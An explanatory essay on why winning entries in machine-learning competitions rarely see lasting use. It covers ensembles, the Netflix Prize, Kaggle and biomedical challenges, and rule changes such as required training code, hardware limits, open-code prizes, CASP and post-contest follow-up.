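Researchers usually find out which parts of a program matter through an ablation study, in which they remove or replace one component at a time and retrain the rest. This takes a lot of computing, and it can't assess how the team worked. Without such a study, a win shows only that one combination of components, settings and effort did well on one test set, so another researcher who wants to borrow a single idea from the winner has to guess which one to take.

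### Why a winning entry can be expensive to use

Many competitors submit an ensemble, a set of models whose predictions they combine. Averaging helps because the models' individual errors partly cancel out. If K models have errors of equal size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then

error of the average = error of one model × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five models cuts the error by 4.1% and averaging 100 cuts it by 5.1%. The other 95 models gain one percentage point, and the ensemble takes 20 times as much computing. That point could move an entrant up thousands of places in a crowded contest, but a company that has to run the program every day may not notice it.

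In the 2021 survey, half of the respondents submitted a single model. Those who combined several used a median of five, and one team used 21. Winners were more likely than other teams to use ensembles, and were 2.5 times as likely to combine different kinds of model.

*Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) describes several such entries from six contests on forecasting sales, restaurant visits and web traffic. In a contest for the grocery chain Corporación Favorita, the winner used two types of model, trained a separate model of each type for each of the 16 days to forecast, and combined the results with two further models. In a contest for the drugstore chain Rossmann, the winner combined many models, which reduced the error by about 5% compared with the best single model. The winner of a Walmart contest also submitted an ensemble, although one of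 its models would have won alone.

An ensemble is hard to maintain as well as slow to run. When a shop changes its product range or a hospital buys a new scanner, someone may have to retrain and retest every model in the ensemble. The team that built it has usually moved on by then, so people who didn't write the code have to do this work. Organisers could limit running time, but a team within the limit would still gain nothing by simplifying its program.

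### What Netflix used from the Netflix Prize

The best-known example of an expensive winner is the Netflix Prize, and Netflix employees have described what the company did with the results. In 2006, when Netflix mainly rented out DVDs by post, it offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its members' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. The metric was the root mean squared error:

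RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Ratings ran from one to five stars, and Cinematch's error was about 0.95. Teams could upload predictions once a day. As *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains, Netflix randomly divided the hidden ratings into a "quiz" set and a test set, without telling contestants which ratings were in which. The quiz set served as the public portion of the data and the test set as the private portion.

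Amatriain's *Big & Personal* gives Netflix's account as of 2013. After a year, one team won a Progress Prize with an improvement of 8.43%, having worked more than 2,000 hours and combined 107 algorithms. Netflix received the source code and looked closely at the two best algorithms. One, matrix factorisation, describes each film and member by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The other, a restricted Boltzmann machine, is a type of neural network.

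| Entry | RMSE | Improvement on Cinematch | Used by Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Boltzmann machine alone | 0.8990 | about 5.5% | As part of the pair |
| Matrix factorisation alone | 0.8914 | about 6% | As part of the pair |
| The two combined | 0.88 | about 7.5% | Yes |
| All 107 algorithms | about 0.87 | 8.43% | No |
| Final winner, with hundreds of models | 0.8567 | 10.06% | No |

Two algorithms thus achieved roughly nine-tenths of the improvement that the team got from 107. The team had built them for the contest's 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion, and the algorithms couldn't adapt as members added new ratings. Netflix engineers fixed both problems and put the algorithms into use. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that the company was still using algorithms from the contest to predict ratings nine years after the contest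 began.

The Netflix Prize ended in July 2009 with two teams tied at a root-mean-square error of 0.8567 on the test set. The team that had submitted 20 minutes earlier won. Netflix tested some of the new methods in the winning entry but concluded that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of deploying them.

By then, streaming had also changed the problem Netflix needed to solve. Members renting DVDs chose films that would arrive days later, and Netflix said its recommendations were meant to help them fill their queues (quoted in The Next Web, 2012). Members who streamed could start watching immediately. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explain that star ratings had been the main evidence that someone had watched a DVD. With streaming, the company could see what people watched, when, on what device, and which recommendations they ignored. It found much better ways to help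 members choose than picking films with a high predicted rating.

The last few tenths of a percentage point may have been worth little even for predicting ratings. People rate films inconsistently, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Amatriain notes that this limit was fairly close to the prize threshold, and that this may be why the final improvements took so much work.

Amatriain doesn't give the size of the gains from the million-dollar final entry or the estimated cost of using it, so outsiders can't check whether Netflix was right not to use it. But the Netflix Prize did leave a lasting outcome, since the company used two of the algorithms for years. Some of the useful ideas came from outside the winning teams. According to Amatriain, one of the most interesting findings was a practical way to run matrix factorisation on large datasets, which Simon Funk published in a blog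 post during the contest.

### Why researchers may not follow up

A company has to decide whether an entry is worth the cost of running it. Researchers could use just the idea behind it, but they often have little reason to.

*Why Are Deep Learning Models Not Consistently Winning Recommender Systems Competitions Yet?* (Jannach, Moreira and Oldridge, 2020) compares research papers on recommender systems with the results of the RecSys Challenge, the yearly contest at the field's main conference. In the papers, new deep-learning methods almost always beat older ones. But among the top five entries in each contest from 2017 to 2019, only one relied on deep learning alone, and it came second in 2018. The others relied mostly on carefully designed input variables and older techniques. A common one was gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors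 of those before it. The 2020 winner combined three gradient-boosting models and used more than 100 hand-designed variables.

Jannach and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the difference:

- Contest datasets are often much larger. The 2017 contest had more than 320 million recorded interactions, whereas many papers use 100,000 or fewer.
- Competitors have little time and choose tools that have won before. Academic researchers usually want to propose new network designs and don't spend weeks designing variables.
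- In a paper, the researcher chooses the data, the metric and the rival methods, and then runs the test. In a contest, the host controls the test and each rival tries hard to win.

If researchers don't tune the older methods properly, some of the progress in their papers may not be real. Lack of skill among competitors seems a less likely explanation, because several teams tried neural networks and reported that the networks did worse. The team that came second in 2019 gave its networks the same variables as its boosted trees, and the trees still did better. But companies such as Google have reported gains from deep learning in live services. Jannach and colleagues don't settle on a cause.

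The comparison by Jannach and colleagues suggests why researchers may rarely follow up on winning entries, though it didn't measure how often they do. An entry with 100 variables designed for one company's data is hard to turn into a general method, and researchers who want to publish new network designs have little use for it. Jannach and colleagues also worry about "leaderboard chasing", in which nobody asks why a solution did better or whether the improvement matters in practice.

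Forecasting researchers seem to have missed results worth following up. Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six Kaggle contests held between 2014 and 2018 and say that academics largely ignored them, although every winner's error was more than 25% below that of a simple forecast. By contrast, forecasting researchers discussed M4, a competition run by academics, at length. Bojer and Meldgaard give no citation counts to support their claim of neglect, but they know the field.

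Differences in what the organisers published may partly explain this. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) notes that academic organisers published their results in journals and gave open access to the data and forecasts, so other researchers could respond. The contests on Kaggle put little emphasis on learning how to forecast better and offered only very simple methods for comparison. Many competitors didn't describe their methods either. Bojer and Meldgaard searched the forums for the top 25 entries in each contest and found descriptions for only about 60 of the 150, though these included all six winners.

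The ideas did spread among Kaggle competitors, although someone who counted only academic papers would miss this. Top teams in the Favorita contest borrowed heavily from the boosted trees used in the Rossmann contest and the neural networks used in an earlier contest on Wikipedia traffic.

### What hosts and companies gain

Hosts can also benefit from a contest without using the winning program. *Crowdsourcing Data Science* (2020) reports interviews with ten data scientists about companies that host Kaggle contests. The perceived benefits included discussing the problem with participants and learning about new techniques. The interviews also showed that contests cover only a fraction of the tasks in a typical data science project. The company has to do the rest, which may include deciding what to predict and fitting the model into its other systems. Some hosts mainly want to recruit staff,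 which Bojer and Meldgaard list among the purposes of Kaggle contests.

Other hosts do want a solution. *Data Competitions* (2021) describes the appeal as access to many data scientists who can solve a problem efficiently and cheaply. Ten interviews can't show how common each motive is, and a host that mainly wanted publicity might not admit it.

Luitse, Blanke and Poell (2025), in *AI competitions as infrastructures of power in medical imaging*, examined who gains from 118 medical contests held between 2017 and 2022. Most took place on Grand Challenge, a specialist platform started by a research group at a Dutch university hospital, and the rest on Kaggle. The budget for hosting a Kaggle contest averaged between $85,000 and $200,000, including prizes. Grand Challenge charged at least €5,000 plus the cost of computing and storage. These costs limit who can choose the medical problems that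 thousands of people work on.

Organisers get many attempts at a problem they choose. A contest on detecting glaucoma, for example, attracted 351 participants, and 15 teams submitted a final model. Technology companies gain publicity. H2O.ai, which sells machine-learning software, advertises how many of its employees are Grandmasters, Kaggle's highest rank. Rist, a Japanese company, lets some staff enter contests during working hours. On Kaggle, competitors in medical contests mostly called themselves data scientists, and few of those from industry worked in health. The Grand Challenge platform had many more participants from hospitals.

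Luitse and colleagues used platform documents, leaderboards and public profiles, which show what each group could gain from contests but not how much it gains. They also argue that contests concentrate power among platforms and wealthy institutions, which is harder to establish from these sources. But a company can advertise a high rank as soon as the leaderboard is final, whether or not a hospital ever uses the program.

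### Do unstable rankings explain the lack of lasting outcomes?

Costs and incentives offer one explanation for why so few winning methods survive. Another starts from the unstable rankings that researchers found when they recomputed the results of biomedical challenges:

1. Chance partly decides which entry wins.
2. Researchers and companies later build on the winner and neglect the other entries.
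3. Some of the neglected entries were better.
4. Competitions therefore steer people towards the wrong methods, and few of their results last.

Direct evidence supports the first premise. Small changes to the test cases often changed the winner in the 2015 segmentation tasks, and some later leaderboards have groups of entries that nobody can reliably tell apart. The premise doesn't hold for every contest, since nnU-Net won the Medical Segmentation Decathlon by a clear and stable margin.

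The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Many teams adopted nnU-Net after it won. But the winner of the Favorita contest reused a network that had come sixth in the Wikipedia contest, and Netflix adopted two algorithms from an entry that won an interim prize. A later comparison of unlearning methods cited six of the top seven teams in the 2023 unlearning contest. People who follow a competition closely evidently look beyond first place, although those who read only the headline result may not.

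A direct test of whether rank affects reuse would compare how often people reuse the first-place and second-place entries in contests where the two nearly tied. If people reused the winners far more often, rank would be the likely cause, because the entries hardly differed in quality. The surveys and reanalyses of challenges don't include this comparison.

The third premise faces the same objection as Oakden-Rayner's argument: chance mostly decides between entries that are about equally good, so it matters little which one people adopt. Netflix would have got the same accuracy from either of the tied teams. Bojer and Meldgaard compare first and 50th place in the six forecasting contests. In their figures, 1 means no better than the better of two simple forecasts, and 0.40 means 60% less error:

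| Contest | 1st place | 50th place |
|---|---|---|
| Corporación Favorita | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Recruit Restaurant | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Walmart Stormy Weather | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Rossmann | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Wikipedia | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Walmart Store Sales | 0.73 | 0.89 |

In the Favorita and restaurant contests, a company could have used the 50th-place entry instead of the winner's and lost very little accuracy. The choice mattered in the Walmart Store Sales contest, where the 50th-place entry's error was about a fifth higher than the winner's.

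A rough calculation suggests that people lose little accuracy by always choosing the winner. Suppose two entries each face 1,000 test cases, and each score has an independent standard error of 1.26 percentage points, as in the earlier example of models with 80% accuracy. The worse entry wins often only when the two are close in true accuracy, so choosing it loses little. Whatever the true gap, the average loss is at most about 0.3 points.

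The loss can be larger with more entries, because more rivals could beat the best entry by chance. If one entry is two points better than 19 equally good rivals, one of the rivals wins nearly 60% of the time, so the average loss is about 1.2 points. Entries in a real contest face the same cases and tend to make similar errors, which reduces the loss, but a test set of only 20 scans would increase it.

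The objection is weaker for anything the score doesn't measure. In the *Snowcast Showdown*, a contest to forecast how much water mountain snow holds, the top five scores were very close, but DrivenData's *Meet the winners of the Snowcast Showdown competition* reports that the winning entries performed differently in the peak snow and melt seasons. The seven neck-fracture models tested in Toronto had nearly equal contest scores, but one did far worse than the others at the hospital. Near-tied entries may also differ greatly in running cost. A company that adopts the winner without checking the runners-up could miss a much more suitable program, even if it loses very little accuracy on the contest's own test.

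Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't fully follow. If people adopt the wrong method and keep using it, the competition has still had a lasting outcome. The argument explains why few outcomes last only if it adds a further step, such as people trying the winner, finding it no better than what they had, and giving up on it. Isensee and colleagues tested Auto3DSeg, which had won several challenges, and found that it did worse than nnU-Net when they ran it as supplied. Their result shows how this step could happen, but one example can't show that it happens often.

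Netflix did not use the final winning entry, although it had tested some of the entry's methods and knew that they improved accuracy. It decided against them because of the engineering work involved and because it had moved on from predicting ratings. Both reasons would have applied even if the ranking had been more reliable, so unstable rankings can't explain this decision either.

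## Design changes meant to make results last

Competition organisers can't stop a company's needs from changing, as Netflix's did, but they can influence how much work an entry needs afterwards and whether anyone else can run it. Several have changed their rules to do so.

### Asking for the code that trains the model

Anyone who wants to adapt a winning program to another disease usually needs its training code, and a written description is a poor substitute, as Reinke, Grab and Maier-Hein found when they rebuilt seven entries. Boulogne, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *The STOIC2021 COVID-19 AI challenge*, describe a contest in which the finalists had to hand over the training code itself. They compare this format with the two older ones:

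| What teams submit | Who trains the model | Who runs it on the test cases | What others can use later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | The team | The team | Answers for the test cases only |
| A finished model | The team | The organisers | A program for new cases |
| Training code | The organisers | The organisers | The program, and working code to train another |

The third format also lets organisers train entries on data they aren't allowed to publish. STOIC2021 had CT scans of 10,735 people with suspected COVID-19 and released 2,000 of them. The task was to predict from a patient's first scan whether the patient would die or need a breathing tube within a month.

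In the first phase, teams trained models on the 2,000 public scans and submitted the finished models. The 413 people who registered produced 20 teams with a qualifying entry. The organisers invited these teams to the final in order of rank until ten had accepted. Eight of the ten submitted training code, which the organisers ran on 9,724 scans, including the public ones. They then tested the resulting models on another 1,000 scans.

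Five of the eight programs crashed. The organisers then added a practice round on the public scans, in which teams could see the complete error logs. Three of the five teams repaired their code without changing their methods, and it ran successfully the second time. In the end, the organisers trained six of the eight entries:

| Team | First attempt at training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Code 1055 | Crashed | 0.815 |
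| simon.j | Completed | 0.810 |
| Flying Bird | Completed | 0.794 |
| hal9000 | Crashed | 0.788 |
| uaux2 | Crashed | 0.787 |
| etro | Completed | 0.763 |

The winning model had an AUC of about 0.815, which means that for a pair of COVID-19 patients, one who became severely ill and one who didn't, it gave the sicker patient the higher score about 81.5% of the time. The organisers' own simple model had an AUC of 0.775.

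The winner's code was among the five programs that crashed. In an ordinary contest, the team could have published it in good faith, and nobody would have noticed the fault until someone tried to retrain the model. By running the code themselves, the organisers found the fault while the team still had a reason to fix it.

They then released all six sets of code for training and running the models. The strongest evidence for this format is that someone with a new collection of scans can start from code that has already worked on a computer other than its developers'. Boulogne and colleagues suggest the code could be useful for other kinds of 3D medical image, but they didn't measure whether anyone has reused it.

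All six models did better than the versions their teams had trained on the public scans alone. The extra data probably helped, although at least four of the teams had also changed their methods between the two phases. Because simon.j changed nothing and still improved, it offers the clearest comparison.

The results are weaker evidence of which team had the best method. The test set included 158 patients who became severely ill and 423 COVID-19 patients who didn't, so an AUC of about 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, while the winner led by 0.005. Averaging the top three teams' predictions gave an AUC of 0.817, hardly better than the winner alone.

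No one tested the models at other hospitals, because no public dataset recorded the same outcome. Working code also keeps any weaknesses that the contest didn't score. The winning model was the worst of all the finalists' at detecting whether a patient had COVID-19, with an AUC of 0.616. That score didn't count towards the ranking, so the team had no reason to improve it.

#### What it costs to run other people's code

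Each finalist could use two graphics processors for up to 120 hours, or 240 processor-hours, so the first training round needed at most 1,920 processor-hours for eight teams. Training all 119 open-phase entries the same way could have taken 28,560 processor-hours, which is why the organisers restricted the final to a few teams. In the open phase, they saved money by scoring entries on only 200 scans and making teams wait a week between submissions.

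The limits also affected the entries. One team had planned to combine three networks but had time and computing power for only one. The organisers had to read every error message before passing it on, in case it revealed something about the private scans.

Boulogne, Lorenz and colleagues (2023) state in the preprint of their paper that Amazon Web Services paid for the final training, the evaluation and the prizes. A university group without such a sponsor might be able to pay for only two or three finalists, or none. Asking entrants for finished models and published training code would be cheaper, though some of that code would probably crash.

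### Testing entries under the conditions of use

Working code can still be too slow or too large for the hardware it is meant to run on. Organisers who know what that hardware is can set the same limits in the contest. One example is NASA's small inspector spacecraft, which fly around other spacecraft to inspect them and carry very little computing power. An earlier inspector, Seeker, used a program trained to recognise only one type of spacecraft.

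DrivenData ran a contest for NASA called the Pose Bowl. In one track, which had $12,000 in prizes (Schlauch, *NASA Pose Bowl*), entrants had to find a spacecraft of any type in an image. Entries ran on three processor cores with 4 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor. They had to process images one at a time, as they would arrive from a camera, and take only about a second for each (Moshontz and Qi, *Meet the winners of the Pose Bowl challenge*).

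The limits changed what competitors worked on by giving them a reason to make their models faster. Ashish Kumar, who came third, started with a small model that took about 105 minutes to process the test images. Kumar then converted it with OpenVINO, software that makes models run faster on ordinary processors. This cut the time to 30 minutes, which left enough time for a larger and more accurate model.

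Teams had no reason to make their entries faster than the limit required, so the organisers added a bonus for speed. They ran the top three entries from each track on the computer that the inspectors carry and paid the bonus to the fastest. In the detection track, it went to Dung Nguyen Ba, who had come second with a model chosen for its balance of speed and accuracy. With the bonus, Nguyen Ba received $5,000, as much as the winning team.

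According to Lipstein, NASA later put Nguyen Ba's program on a CubeSat, a type of small satellite, where it runs in real time. Lipstein doesn't explain why NASA chose the second-placed entry, but the most likely reason is its speed on the real hardware. If so, the additional test gave NASA information the leaderboard didn't contain.

This is a single success, reported by the company that ran the contest. Lipstein doesn't say how well the program finds real spacecraft, and the competitors had worked only with simulated images. Realistic limits make a good entry easier to use, but they don't make a hard problem easier to solve. The contest's other track had the same sponsor and almost the same limits, with five seconds per image instead of one. Teams had to work out how the camera had moved between images. Only eight teams beat an error of 2.0, the score for assuming no movement, and the best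 reached 1.90.

Strict limits can also exclude ideas too early. A method that is too slow for today's spacecraft may be practical on the next generation of hardware, and researchers who want to know what is possible may prefer a contest with generous limits. In Mendrik and Aylward's terms, strict limits suit a deployment challenge much better than an insight challenge.

### Making open code a condition of the prize

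Many competitions let teams keep their code private, so a good method may disappear when its developers move on. Organisers can require winners to publish their code, but if they wait until the results are known, a winning team may decide that its method is worth more than the prize, and losing teams have no reason to tidy up their code.

Since 2025, the ARC Prize, a set of contests on puzzles that test reasoning, has required teams to share their solutions before seeing their final scores. For 2026, it specified licences that let anyone use a team's own code for any purpose, and it required any outside code in the entry to be open source. In the track on static puzzles, prize-eligible teams that don't publish are removed from the contest, under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

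Another track, on interactive games, offered money for publishing even earlier. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* set aside $75,000 for the best teams that opened their code by the end of June or the end of September, while the contest was still running. Rivals could then build on that code before the final deadline in November. These prizes address the incentive teams have in ordinary contests to hide their best ideas until the end.

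At least one winning entry has clearly been reused. NVARC won the 2025 contest with 24.03% of the private puzzles correct, according to ARC Prize. The following year, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined NVARC's open code with their own program, which uses no neural network. Their program needed less than five minutes of the time allowed, so NVARC's could use nearly all the rest. The combination scored 31.53% on Kaggle's leaderboard, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the two scores come from different leaderboards.

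Scores then rose very quickly. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the top team reached 91.25% in 2026, that four teams passed 85%, and that all the winning solutions are open source. The open-code rule may have helped, but the language models that anyone can download had also improved. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using a language model with 176 billion parameters, heavily compressed to run on four graphics processors. Frieder attributes the result to many choices working together. Nobody can say how much the rule contributed without knowing what the teams would have achieved with the same models but without earlier winners' code.

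Paper submissions to the ARC Prize rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026. Participation grew almost as fast, from 1,455 teams in 2025 to 8,466 across two contests in 2026, so most of the increase in papers probably came from having more entrants.

DARPA, the American defence research agency, used a similar condition in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help, and the finalists had to release their systems as open source to collect their prizes. During the final, the seven systems found many flaws that the organisers had planted, as well as 18 previously unknown flaws in real software, which were useful to find even if nobody ran the systems again. DARPA and a partner agency also offered $1.4 million to teams that built their systems into software used in critical infrastructure.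 This money helps with the cost of adoption, which an open licence leaves to whoever wants to use the code.

#### Whether the rule keeps companies away

A company may stay out of a contest if it has to give away its code. The ARC Prize, which has such a rule, also excludes many commercial systems because entries run without internet access and can't call a company's model. In the track on interactive games, the winning entry scored 72.56%, while the commercial model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the organisers' separate standard test. The conditions differed, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the open-code rule lowers the top score. The organisers can still use the separate test to compare open entries with closed systems without paying prizes to the closed ones.

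The loss would be smaller in most biomedical challenges, where few participants come from companies. But few participants enter for the prize money, so the threat of losing a prize may not persuade many to publish. Many more want to be part of the challenge's publication, and STOIC2021 made use of this by offering authorship to members of teams that submitted training code to the final. Such an offer is easy for organisers to make, and it should appeal to academic teams that have no hope of winning.

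### Repeating the test, or never closing it

A one-off competition can show who did best that year, but not whether the field is improving. Researchers who have a better idea six months later have no fair way to prove it. Organisers can repeat the contest with new test cases or keep the original leaderboard open.

CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has taken place every two years since 1994 and is the best-known example of a repeated competition. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just determined but not published, or will soon determine. Competitors receive only each protein's sequence of amino acids, its building blocks. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures without knowing which team made which prediction. Because the structures aren't public when the teams make their predictions, nobody can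 have trained on the answers.

The main score is an average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the share of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, and the other three shares use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A prediction that gets 60%, 80%, 90% and 98% of the amino acids within these limits scores 82, the average of the four. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, from the company DeepMind, had a median score of about 92.

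AlphaFold 2 became one of the most widely used results that any competition has tested. DeepMind published the code in 2021, and by 2022 it had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Two of the program's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. CASP was only partly responsible for this success, because DeepMind trained the program on structures that laboratories had been publishing for decades. But CASP gave researchers outside the company good reason to believe the result, because it was a blind test and they could compare the result with a long record of earlier scores.

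It is also unclear whether a strict open-code rule would have helped at CASP. DeepMind released the AlphaFold 2 code months after the contest, although CASP hadn't required it to. A rule like the ARC Prize's might have led the company to release the code sooner, or it might have led the company not to enter.

*Academic Competitions*, by Escalante and Kruchinina, describes other long series, including ImageNet, a yearly contest on recognising objects in photographs that ran from 2010 to 2017. Competitors struggled with the size of the problem for the first two years. In the third, the neural network AlexNet reduced the error rate drastically, and most work on image recognition soon moved to similar networks. If the organisers had stopped after two editions, ImageNet might have seemed like another contest that produced few lasting results. Escalante and Kruchinina think the contest helped these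 methods spread but did not cause their invention.

Escalante and Kruchinina also credit VOC, an object-detection contest that ended in 2012, with contributing to YOLO, a family of detection programs. All three prize-winning entries in the Pose Bowl's detection track used a version of YOLO. An outcome can therefore appear more than ten years later, in a contest run by a different organiser. Escalante and Kruchinina say they picked breakthrough competitions, so their survey can't show how often a long series produces lasting results.

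#### Leaderboards that stay open

Repeating a contest requires new data each time. Keeping the leaderboard open takes less work, because organisers can reuse the same hidden answers. The Cell Tracking Challenge, which tests software that follows individual cells through microscope videos, began in 2013 as a contest linked to a conference. In 2017, its organisers started accepting entries all year round.

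A leaderboard that stays open after a competition may be less informative than the original contest. After STOIC2021 ended, the organisers reopened the leaderboard based on 200 scans and offered access to a larger one, with 800, on request. The smaller set has only 30 severely ill patients, so an AUC of 0.8 on it has a standard error of about 0.05, ten times the gap between first and second place in the final. A new method could easily appear better or worse than the old winner by chance.

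Hidden test sets also become less reliable with repeated use. Each score gives researchers a little more information about the test cases, although organisers can limit this with a scheme such as the Ladder, which shows a new score only after a clear improvement. A test also stops being useful when the best entries all do very well on it. The winning score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% to 91% in a single year, and Faisal reports that the organisers are already preparing a replacement. Publishing rank intervals, which show the places an entry could plausibly hold, would help organisers notice when a leaderboard can no longer distinguish the top entries.

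CASP largely avoids the first of these problems because every edition uses new proteins. It depends on laboratories willing to hold back or share unpublished structures, and most fields have no similar source of new test data. Medical challenges would need specialists to outline hundreds of new scans for each edition. A reasonable compromise might be to leave the old leaderboard open and add a small, new test set every year or two.

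### Planning for the year afterwards

In *Towards impactful challenges*, a chapter of *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, Marot, Rousseau and Xu (2023) focus on what organisers do after the contest, whereas the other changes affect the contest itself. They write that many challenges "shine briefly and are then forgotten". They mainly advise organisers to set aside staff and money before the contest starts, and to allow for at least a year of follow-up work in any grant application.

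Marot and colleagues recommend that organisers announce a questionnaire in the last few days of a competition, because competitors soon move on after it ends. Organisers should ask all teams, not only the leaders, what techniques they used, how long they spent and how much computing they needed. They should also keep a log of events during the contest and search the web for what competitors write about it.

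A search of this kind explained why one competitor in a particle physics contest finished first on the public leaderboard but seventh on the private one. The organisers came across the competitor's blog, which described a script that automatically submitted slightly altered entries five times a day, the maximum allowed, to find a lucky score. Nobody had mentioned it on the contest's forum.

After the contest, organisers should rerun the winning code and test which parts of it matter. They can also try combining the best parts of different entries. The most interesting entries may not be near the top, and the leaderboard does not show their particular strengths and weaknesses. In a contest on reconstructing particle tracks, the entry in 100th place interested the physicists because it was good at finding an unusual kind of track, despite its poor overall score. The second-placed entry was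 highly original but needed too much computing to be practical.

The chance to co-write a paper gives competitors a reason to help with this analysis. The ARCLab Prize, a contest on AI in space, invites its top three teams to write a single journal paper with the organisers, according to MIT AeroAstro's *ARCLab announces winners of the 2025 ARCLab Prize for AI Innovation*. Each team's final score also depends partly on reviewers' opinions of its technical report, so teams have to explain their methods while they are still competing, rather than voluntarily afterwards.

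Marot and colleagues also advise turning the competition into a benchmark, which accepts entries indefinitely and can sort them by several scores instead of one. They note that the conversion usually takes a lot of repetitive work, and recommend the free platform Codabench for it. Their co-author Xu helped develop Codabench and so has an interest in recommending it, but the advice to convert would apply to any platform that someone keeps running.

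A paper and a benchmark mainly help researchers. Before a program can go into use, an organisation has to take responsibility for it, with staff who can adapt it and a reason to keep paying them. Lipstein advises partners to plan before the contest how they would build on a strong result. NASA was well placed to do this with the Pose Bowl because it had sponsored the contest and had spacecraft that needed the program. After a contest on detecting harmful algae in lakes, DrivenData's engineers worked with NASA and state health agencies to turn the winning models into a tool.

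Such plans can waste money, because organisers have to reserve staff before they know whether any entry will be worth developing. Organisers could reduce this risk by setting a minimum standard in advance and releasing follow-up money only if an entry meets it. In the Pose Bowl, for instance, a sensible standard would have released money for the detection track but not for the camera-movement track.

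### Telling good advice from good funding

Most of this advice comes from people who have run many competitions, and much of it is probably sound. But Marot and colleagues don't compare competitions that followed their advice with competitions that didn't. A simple comparison would be hard to interpret, because some competitions have advantages that might help them produce lasting results even under ordinary rules. STOIC2021 had money from Amazon and scans from more than 10,000 patients, the Pose Bowl had a sponsor with its own spacecraft, and the ARC Prize offered $2 million in 2026.

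Comparing models within one contest rules out differences in funding between contests as an explanation for improvement. In STOIC2021, the organisers did this by testing each team's models from both phases on the same patients. The improvement they found was in accuracy, and nobody has made a similar comparison for later use.

A platform that hosts many contests could test whether extra support makes results last. It could choose at random which contests get a follow-up grant or a dedicated engineer, then check three years later which winning programs people still use. If 10% of winners were still in use without the grant and 30% with it, the platform would need about 62 contests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the grant raised the share only to 15%, it would need nearly 700 in each group. Codabench hosts enough new contests each year for the smaller trial,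 though the grants would be expensive.
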